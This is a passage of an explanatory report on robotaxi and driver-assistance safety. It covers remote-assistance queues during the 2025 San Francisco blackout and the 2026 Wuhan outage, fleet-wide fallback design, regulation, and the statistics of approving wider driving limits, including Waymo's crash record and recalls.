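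Some new Level 2 systems move in this direction. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes one that lets drivers nudge the car through awkward situations without switching the system off. S&P Global reports that a BMW system has drivers confirm a lane change with their eyes. But drivers go back to passive monitoring when they aren't nudging or confirming anything, so these features offer only part of the benefit.

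Combining two people's worth of steering can also create new errors. A simple design blends the two commands:

steering angle = w × driver's angle + (1 − w) × machine's angle

where w is the driver's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose a crate falls onto the road. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine 10 degrees right, and either path would miss it. With w = 0.5, the wheels point straight ahead and the car hits the crate.

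Giving the driver priority in every disagreement avoids this problem, but a startled driver could override a good manoeuvre. If the machine had priority instead, the driver could not steer around a hazard that the software had missed. A better rule might let the driver choose the direction while an independent monitor can still brake.

Shared control also lacks much of what people want from automation. A driver who has to keep steering can't read or rest, and a person who can't drive can't use it at all. It is a poor fit for robotaxis because a remote assistant who sees the road with a delay can't safely share the steering from moment to moment.

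## What happens when a whole fleet stops or asks for help at once?

Remote steering is sensitive to delay, so most robotaxi companies limit remote staff to remote assistance, in which they give advice or confirmation while the car controls its own motion. This works while only a few cars need help. But a power cut or server failure can make every robotaxi in a city stop or ask for help within minutes. A rule that is suitably cautious for one car can then leave stopped cars blocking streets across the city.

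### How remote assistance works

Seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey (2026). Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, said it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A typical exchange goes like this:

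1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could proceed without help.
2. Software assigns the question to a free assistant who has the right training.
3. The assistant looks at the scene, then answers or suggests a path.
4. The car decides whether to use the advice, and keeps driving itself throughout.
5. The assistant becomes available to any other car.

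Waymo reports a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so most of that time must be spent assigning the question and waiting for the assistant to look and answer. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies.

Tesla gives its operators more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), but they can take over only when it is stationary or barely moving. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

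None of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate how close the assistants are to being overloaded on an ordinary day.

### When the assistant is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus in all. The account does not yet give a probable cause.

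Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars will reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way. But this car asked about the signals because it was unsure of them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

A second assistant could check answers that might endanger someone. If each assistant were wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice, the gain would be smaller because both would see the same images and might misread them in the same way. Checking an answer would also double the staff time it takes, which matters most when many cars need help at once.

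### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars, which treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited at the junction for an answer.

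The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission with city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
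| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
| 17:28 | City staff ask Waymo's emergency hotline to move the car |
| 17:55 | Staff call again to ask when Waymo's field team will arrive. At about the same time, Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one delayed a city bus or tram by 41 minutes. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The assistants and the hotline were therefore overloaded during the same emergency.

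Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, 63 in all according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's filing shows that some cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops rather than cars.

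Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop. That might be acceptable for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars together made an average of nearly 150 long stops an hour.

The backlog does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before the requests surged. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during that period. The city had also struggled to reach Waymo during an emergency in June 2025. Its dispatchers made five calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

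### Was it a software failure?

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the Waymo incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports that view. Waymo knew about the dark traffic signals for hours before it suspended service. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's staff said they had not cancelled trips at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return.

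The cars' design also contributed, because it let them wait in the road until they got an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it may be better classified as Level 3 than Level 4, because it depends on a person to resolve the problem.

Before Waymo explained the jams, Smith also suggested that the mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo has since confirmed a backlog, but it has not published enough detail to show whether better queue management would have shortened it.

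### How a small rise becomes a backlog

Suppose a fleet sends 200 requests a minute, and each one takes an assistant 20 seconds. That is 4,000 seconds of work a minute, enough to occupy about 67 people. A team of 70 can handle at most 210 requests a minute. These request figures are illustrative because Waymo does not disclose its own.

The table uses standard queueing theory and assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length.

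| Requests per minute | Assistants needed | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 60 | Less than 1 second |
| 200 | 67 | 3 to 4 seconds |
| 209 | Almost 70 | About 1 minute |
| 220 | 73 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

A 10% rise in requests would overwhelm the team, although a manager who saw waits of 3 or 4 seconds might think it was coping well. At 220 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 42 minutes, a new request waits two minutes. After an hour, the queue holds 600 requests and the wait is nearly three minutes.

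The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall back to 200 a minute, the team can clear only ten more a minute than arrive, so it needs another hour to catch up. This may be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service, though the cars also still had to get off the streets.

Real fleets differ from this model in ways that partly cancel out. A car waiting for an answer may not ask anything else, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block the cars behind it, and they may then ask for a way around it. Waymo's 70 assistants also serve several cities, so a blackout in one city could delay answers in the others.

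### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road instead of queuing for confirmation. Police began receiving reports at about 9 p.m. A traffic officer said the problem affected at least 100 cars, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes some passengers who were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some passengers waited nearly two hours.

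There are two accounts of the cause:

- **The police account:** A preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the servers or the network. Police said nobody was injured and that the investigation was continuing.
- **The press account:** ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and says that several vehicles ran into the back of stopped ones. It does not name a source for the cause.

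A customer service agent told one passenger by phone that there was a network fault, which fits the press account, but the agent may not have known the real cause. On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. An article by FintecDaily (2026) on 5 September mentions no such report and says Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, although the service had partly restarted on the outskirts of the city in August.

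If the press account is right, the failure shows the danger of giving every car the same lease from the same server. Suppose each of 100 cars is out of contact for one minute a day. If the outages are independent, usually no more than one car is out of contact at any moment. If they all come from one server that fails for a minute a day, each car still loses a minute, but all 100 stop together. A company that tested its fallback on one car at a time would not notice the difference.

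On its own, a longer lease would help only if the server recovered before the lease expired. It would do more good if the cars used the extra time to leave the ring road and park. A car that has lost contact with the cloud can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it doesn't need to stop in a fast lane unless something else is wrong.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Electricity engineers met a similar problem with solar panels. The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when generators supply more power than people are using. German rules once required small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. That rule is reasonable for one roof, but by 2011 Germany had so many solar panels that disconnecting them all at once could have turned a small surplus into a severe shortage.

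If the panels covered by the rule were supplying 10 gigawatts when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, the grid would lose all of it almost instantly. The continental European grid keeps only about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses, so the frequency would drop sharply and some areas might lose power. The cycle could begin again if the panels all reconnected as soon as the frequency recovered.

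Engineers kept the threshold but made the response gradual. Above 50.2 Hz, newer inverters (the devices that connect solar panels to the grid) reduce their output by 40% for each additional hertz, and disconnect only at 51.5 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, the panels in the example would cut their output by 0.4 gigawatts instead of 10. Some older inverters could not do this, so technicians gave them different cut-off frequencies so that they would disconnect in small groups. A 2012 regulation required changes to roughly 300,000 existing systems, which would have been unnecessary if the original rule had allowed for growth.

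A fleet can reduce its activity in steps, even though a single car can't partly stop. When the cloud connection fails, every car could immediately refuse new passengers. Cars near a safe parking place could stop there, while the others finished their trips or left the main roads before stopping. The operator could also bring the cars back in small groups so that they don't all contact the server at once.

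### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More local authority | Cars need fewer answers | Nobody catches some of their mistakes |
| Spare staff | The team can absorb a surge | The company pays people who have little to do on most days |
| Varied fallbacks | Cars do not all stop at once or in the same places | Testing takes longer, and police find the cars harder to predict |
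| Fleet coordination | Staff help the most disruptive cars first and keep others away | One bad instruction can affect every car |

Waymo has mainly chosen to give its cars more authority. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there do not need to ask for help at dark signals. Suppose a blackout raises the fleet's requests to 600 a minute, and each assistant can handle three a minute. Waymo would need 200 assistants without the change, but only 50 if marking the area eliminates three-quarters of the requests.

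The added risk from dropping the check depends on how often assistants prevent a bad crossing, which Waymo has not published. If they prevented one bad crossing in every 2,000 checks, dropping 7,000 checks would allow three or four. If they almost always told the car to go, the check would mostly add delay. Waymo could use its logs to find out how often assistants told a car to wait at a dark signal and how often they were right.

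A message from headquarters can't help if the blackout also takes down the mobile network. But a car that has passed several dark signals in a row could work out that the power is off across the area. Questions to assistants should also expire. If no answer comes within 30 seconds, for example, the car could cross slowly when the junction is clear, or turn away from the junction and park if it is still unsure. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, says its lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if an assistant does not respond.

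Spare staff would cope better with problems nobody anticipated, which a blackout message does not cover. In the queue example, four more assistants would be enough for 220 requests a minute, but a surge to 600 would take 130 more. Few companies would pay that many people to wait for an emergency. They could train other employees to answer simple questions, but those people would have to start within minutes, before the queue grew too long.

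A company that is short of staff can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. If each car in a blackout asks for help once every two minutes and an answer takes 20 seconds, 70 assistants can support at most 420 cars. Knowing this limit, a company could keep other cars out of the area before a queue formed. But people would then lose a way to travel when trains and trams may also have stopped.

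The order in which assistants answer matters too. Smith notes that some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other. If three are stuck in a line, answering the one at the back first achieves nothing. A queue ordered strictly by arrival time may do that, whereas a coordinated system would help the front car first and give priority to any car blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the city that it had created a form of triage, according to SFCTA, but it did not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

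### California's emergency rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of receiving an official order to clear it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

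The company should need few extra staff to meet the first limit. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If each call had lasted two minutes and the calls had come at random, two dedicated staff would have kept only about 2% of callers waiting. Real calls come in clusters, so the company might need a few more people. But it would not have to expand its whole assistance team, as long as the hotline staff did other work only when no emergency was under way.

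A quick answer does not by itself move the car. City staff asked Waymo at 17:28 to move the car blocking the ambulance, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when the field team would arrive. The rules also require companies to give emergency services access to a manual override. That might have helped more in this case, but it leaves firefighters to move the cars themselves. City and Waymo officials agreed at the hearing that first responders already do too much of this work.

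The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, not to clearing the area. A car in a traffic jam may be unable to leave, and a car waiting for an assistant may not move until it gets an answer. Sending several hundred cars out of one district could also jam the streets around it. A rule on how quickly most cars must leave would be more useful, but it would need exceptions for blocked roads, and companies would dispute which roads were blocked.

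An order to clear an area can work like a lease, expiring unless it is extended. A May 2024 draft of the underlying law, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), required each order to state how long it would last and let officials extend it, so a forgotten order would not keep cars out of a district for weeks.

The regulations also require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised and let the state restrict fleet size. These rules address the problem more directly than the time limits, because regulators can slow a company's growth if its cars keep getting stuck.

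### The Chinese standard on failed assistance

China is addressing the problem in the car itself. ifeng reports that the final draft of a mandatory standard, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated driving system to act reasonably on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to a remote assistant. The automated driving standard due to apply in China from July 2027 probably developed from this draft.

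A rule like this would have applied to both stoppages, whichever account of the cause in Wuhan is correct. In San Francisco, help came too slowly, and the cars had no plan except to keep waiting. But Baidu could argue that an immediate stop is a "reasonable" response to a lost connection, because it is simple and a moving car might hit someone. Regulators would have to specify that a car that can still drive safely may not stop in a fast lane, and then test many cars together.

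California's time limits and China's rule would work well together. Cars that can park themselves without help need less attention during a blackout, and a company that answers its hotline can deal with the few that fail to park.

### Who should have to prove that they are ready?

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the city that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But in its filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo said that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. It argued that its cars had recognised the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already made improvements.

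Tesla used the blackout to argue for its own approach. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that Tesla told the same commission that assistants based in the United States know local road rules better, have better network connections and are more reliable. That may be true for some questions, although the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in the United States. In San Francisco, many cars stood still for minutes because too many requests had arrived, and moving every assistant to the United States would have saved only about a tenth of a second in each direction.

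Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Both also want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and to make companies practise them with the city.

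Their case is stronger than Waymo's. Fixing how cars handle dark traffic signals does not prepare a fleet for an earthquake that damages roads, mobile masts and assistance centres at once. Waymo has assistance centres in several locations and says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact. But that ability matters most when hundreds of cars need somewhere to park within the same few minutes, and tests of individual cars do not measure whether they could all do so.

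Conditions based on fleet size could also discourage a company from expanding a service that causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Waymo says its own does. Regulators could reduce that risk by letting a company grow as soon as it passed a realistic drill. In the drill, the company could cut the connection to a large simulated fleet at rush hour, flood its real assistants with requests, and measure how many cars blocked a lane and how long the city took to get an ambulance through.

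## How much evidence justifies wider limits?

An emergency drill can show whether a company is ready to run more cars. Letting each car drive in more places or in worse weather requires other evidence, because the car will face situations its old limits excluded.

### Widening in stages

Designers can widen a machine's limits step by step. A robotaxi that already drives itself on city streets might move onto freeways like this:

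| Stage | What happens | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A person drives, and the software records what it would have done | How other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices |
| Advise | The software suggests actions, and the person decides | How the software performs when nobody checks it |
| Act in a narrow range | The car drives itself on one freeway, by day and in dry weather | How it handles night, rain and other freeways |
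| Extend | The company adds conditions one at a time | How it handles combinations it has not met |

Google's cooling software similarly moved from advising operators to changing settings itself within a narrow range. Waymo tests first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Adding one condition at a time makes failures easier to explain. If a company adds night driving, rain and a new city in the same week, it can't easily tell which one caused a rise in hard braking. But ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so companies have to pick the combinations most likely to cause trouble, such as rain at night.

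### Why a good record may not carry over

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a serious crash, under limits that keep it off flooded roads. Those miles provide almost no evidence about how the cars would handle a flooded road.

Even hazards inside the limits may be rare. If a car meets a police officer directing traffic once in 100,000 miles, the fleet does so about 1,000 times in 100 million miles. If the cars respond correctly every time, the company can be 95% confident that they fail in no more than about 3 of every 1,000 such encounters, or about 3 times per 100 million miles. In a district full of stadiums, where officers direct traffic 50 times as often, the same failure rate would allow up to about 150 failures per 100 million miles.

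### How many miles without a death?

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

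n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, roughly 275 million miles. If one person died during those miles, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Used as a condition for approval, this test would reject many good cars. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail 95% of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would fail 78% of the time, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would fail 26% of the time. Measuring the death rate precisely takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, for a fleet with the human rate, an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

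Less severe outcomes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The table applies the same formula to the human rates in the report.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The last two distances are minimums, since any real fleet will have some crashes. Minor crashes are also an imperfect guide to deadly ones. A car at 65 mph has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and software that avoids scrapes in city traffic may respond badly to a stationary lorry on a freeway. Crash counts leave out harm without a collision, such as when a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance in San Francisco.

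### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. All crashes count, whoever was at fault.

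| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

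Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo does this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data outsiders need to repeat the calculations. It takes its own crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road.

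The benchmark is also disputable. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day either, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study, still under peer review, that covered 25 million miles. In the study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so vehicle age explains little of the gap. No equivalent comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

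Rear-end injury crashes fell the least, by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Some rear-end crashes may involve drivers who ran into a robotaxi that had stopped needlessly, but the published categories do not separate them.

Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. That evidence does not show how they perform elsewhere. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have raised the same limitation, because the data come from pre-mapped urban roads and catastrophic crashes are rare.

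### What the crash record missed

While Waymo was building this record, it had to correct three faults through software recalls. A software recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, which the company can usually make without bringing the cars in. Waymo described the faults in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

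| Hazard | What the cars did | Cars recalled | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | One empty car slowed for deep water on a 40 mph road in April 2026 but did not stop | 3,791 | Tighter limits on weather and location the same day |
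| Freeway roadworks | Drove into closed or active work zones in Phoenix in April 2026 and near San Francisco in May | 3,871 | Restrictions on freeway driving |

The school-bus fault led to 12 citations but no collisions, so it did not affect the crash statistics. It came from a software change and had little to do with expansion into new territory, whereas the freeway fault appeared within months of Waymo opening California freeways to passengers in November 2025.

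The other two faults recurred after Waymo's first responses. About two weeks after the flood recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). It resumed freeway driving on 25 June after a software update, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later.

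On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a Waymo car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

For these hazards, failures per encounter would be a more useful measure than crashes per mile. If cars handle 300 freeway closures without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that they fail at no more than about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would have to handle about 30,000 without a mistake. Waymo's recall report describes 13 cases from April and May but doesn't give the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate.

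Fleet growth makes such failures more visible even if the rate stays the same. A problem that occurs once a month in one fleet will occur about every six days in a fleet five times as large. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo's fleet had grown fivefold, and quotes a federal regulator's objection that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

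### Three ways to approve wider limits

California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment. In each phase, light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles and heavy ones 500,000, according to the California DMV. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day could finish a 50,000-mile phase in 50 days.

A 50,000-mile test can reveal only common faults. If a car completes it without a crash, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the car crashes no more than about 60 times per million miles. That limit is more than 30 times the human crash rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. After 500,000 miles without a crash, the limit is still about three times the human rate. Neither distance provides useful statistical evidence about deaths.

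California also requires a safety case, the structured argument that the UN rules for driverless cars rely on. A safety case can use simulations and staged tests to cover hazards that test cars are unlikely to meet, such as a child lying in the road. Waymo uses one to decide whether its system is ready for the road, but its cars still drove into roadworks.

The FDA takes another approach to medical devices that change after approval. A law passed in December 2022 lets it approve a "predetermined change control plan". In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A plan for an insulin pump might allow the manufacturer to retrain the glucose predictor, provided the predictor's errors on a fixed set of recordings don't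 increase, but not to raise the maximum dose.

| Approval method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test mileage | Faults that appear often in ordinary driving | Rare hazards, and faults from later updates |
| Safety case | Weak protection against hazards on the manufacturer's list | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Planned-change approval | Updates that fail the agreed tests | Side effects that the tests do not cover |

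The methods work best together. Mileage is an easy first check, the safety case sets out which hazards need their own evidence, and a change plan keeps that evidence up to date. Regulators would have to check that the plan was narrow enough, because permission to "improve driving behaviour" would cover almost any change.

### Why software updates need the same scrutiny

A software update can change how a car behaves on familiar streets. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes wrongly calculated that a stopped Waymo car was in a school bus's way, and the car drove on. Tests of the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement. To catch the fault, Waymo needed to test the whole car around school buses, even though the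 update was not meant to change how the car behaved around them.

Waymo's overall crash record cannot quickly reveal this kind of fault, because it combines miles driven with many software versions. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. At its past rate of serious crashes, it would have one with only about one version in six. If an update tripled that rate, the fleet would still have a 59% chance of avoiding a serious crash until the next version arrived.

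Waymo says it evaluates every new version before release. Updating a few cars first adds another check, but only if the company waits long enough before updating the rest. Suppose a fault appears in each car about once every 500 days of driving. If 30 cars get the update, the company has a 57% chance of seeing the fault within two weeks, and needs about 50 days for a 95% chance. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, the same fault would appear about six times a day. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses, floods and roadworks could find some faults before any car receives the update.

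### When limits should narrow again

California's DMV can now restrict where a company's self-driving cars operate, how fast and in what weather. It used this power to close freeways to Waymo while leaving city streets open. A restriction that covers only the conditions where a fault occurs preserves most of the service, so a regulator can justify it sooner than a complete shutdown.

A company whose cars drive at speed past road workers should narrow the limit as soon as they repeatedly make a mistake that could kill someone and that it cannot yet explain, without waiting for an injury. It should do the same when a fix fails, because that casts doubt on its explanation of the cause.

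Reopening freeways to Waymo's robotaxis should take more evidence than a few weeks without a mistake. If the cars wrongly entered one in every 1,000 freeway closures before a fix, they would have a 61% chance of handling the next 500 without a mistake even if the fix did nothing. Their chance of handling the next 3,000 without a mistake would be only 5%. The DMV has not set a required number of closures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

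Restrictions have drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that avoiding freeways could change the length and cost of rides. Some passengers may switch to human drivers, who have more injury crashes on city streets. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the possibility that accepting small risks early could bring larger safety gains later, as the cars improve with experience.

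That argument is weaker when a company can gain the experience more safely. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene if a car heads for a closed lane. The crash in Tempe showed that a person in the car is an imperfect safeguard, but Waymo can collect much of the missing evidence this way without sending empty cars past road workers.
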